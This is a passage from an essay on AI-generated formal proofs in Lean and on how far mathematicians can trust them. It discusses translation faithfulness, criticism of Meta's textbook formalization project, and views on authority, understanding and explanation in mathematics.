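A translator also probably doesn't need to settle whether n exists. It could write the Lean statement as "there is a smallest such n, and the identity holds for r = 1/(n + 1)". If no such n exists, this statement is false and has no proof, which is the right outcome for a faulty text. The prover then has to settle whether n exists, and mathematicians have long accepted that no program can settle every question of that kind. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the faulty text. By that standard,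 people can't translate reliably either. Most mathematicians would say that the textbook's author should have proved that n exists.

The example does show how one of Lean's default values can hide a faulty definition, much as division by zero can. But a Meta project that Bastounis and colleagues describe is better evidence about practice than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta reported that its system had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Within months, Lean users examined the output and objected. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find an accurate one. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only results already in Mathlib. Meta had left most of the checking for faithfulness to other AI systems. None of this involved undecidable questions, and newer models mistranslate textbook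 statements far less often than those of a year ago.

### Authority and explanation

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it, and over time either grow more confident in it or find a flaw. They were criticizing the formal verification of computer programs, because they thought its proofs were too long and dull for anyone to read, so this process could never start. Ordinary mathematics, they thought, managed without formal proofs. In a passage that Bernstein quotes, they wrote that for almost all theorems no formal deduction "ever took place or ever will".

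That prediction has not held up well. By 2020, mathematicians had begun to use Lean. *The Future of Mathematics*, a later post on Lipton's blog from that year, observed that "now the argument is flipped", since the question had become whether mathematics should be more like programming.

Their account of trust has held up better. Nobody has read the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, but people have tried to break Lean's kernel, published its bugs, written rival kernels and argued over definitions. Much of the social process has moved from individual proofs to the checkers and the formal statements. Scrutiny of a kernel benefits every theorem it checks, so this is an improvement over scrutinizing proofs one at a time.

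In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes that he believes theorems checked in Lean but finds this unsatisfying because it is "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when compelled. Lean mechanises the sceptic's role, but a human sceptic also learns from the exchange. Friedman takes an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries hard to picture a third point ends up convinced of the claim and with a clearer mental picture. Friedman therefore does not think he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

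"Authority" is a fair description of what most people rely on, since few will ever rerun a check. But anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a Lean check using a program that somebody else wrote, and an expert's opinion can't be tested that way. Written mathematics relies on authority too. By Friedman's standard, hardly anyone could know the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof contained a serious error that a formalization project exposed. His argument is more convincing about what mathematicians want from a proof than about what makes a theorem certain.

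In *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, doubts that mathematicians ever had the certainty they claimed. He recounts that David Hilbert defined a mathematical proof as what is now called a formal proof. Mathematicians proudly adopted this definition, but Nesterov knows of nobody who ever submitted an article in that form, and he calls the result "a convenient lie". He compares a Lean proof that nobody understands to a neural network that beats chess grandmasters. People accept the program because it runs, although no one can explain what insight it uses.

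Others expect computer checking to free people for the work that Friedman values. De Bruijn wrote in 1991 that with computer-checked proofs referees "need not bother about correctness" and could concentrate on whether a paper was interesting and new. Buzzard (2022), in *What is the point of computers?*, argued that the same tools would help people communicate and teach mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is some evidence for this view, since people began to explain and shorten its proof within days of the check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes a more modest use, in which he verifies his own papers in Lean and uses it to improve his research. He has also published instructions for other mathematicians who subscribe to a leading AI model. He already knows the arguments he checks, so Lean makes him more certain of them without reducing his understanding.

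That is harder to achieve when an AI system wrote both versions. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists initiated a declaration that treats solved problems as only a proxy for understanding and warns against mass-producing true-or-false verdicts (quoted in Bastounis and colleagues). A company that has published a checked theorem has little incentive to explain it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but alarmed by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think this rush would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

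A mismatch between paper and code does the most harm to readers who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true, because they may learn an argument that doesn't work. Readers who only need the theorem can ignore the paper. Bastounis and colleagues add that future AI systems would train on such papers.

An alternative is to write the explanation from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that this raises the same problem in reverse, since somebody must check that the prose matches the code. They are right, but this check is easier to do piece by piece. If each step of the explanation names the Lean lemma it describes, a reader who doubts a step can look up what the kernel accepted. OpenAI's paper on Navier–Stokes gives an argument that GPT-6 Astra partly replaced, so some steps in the paper have no such lemma.
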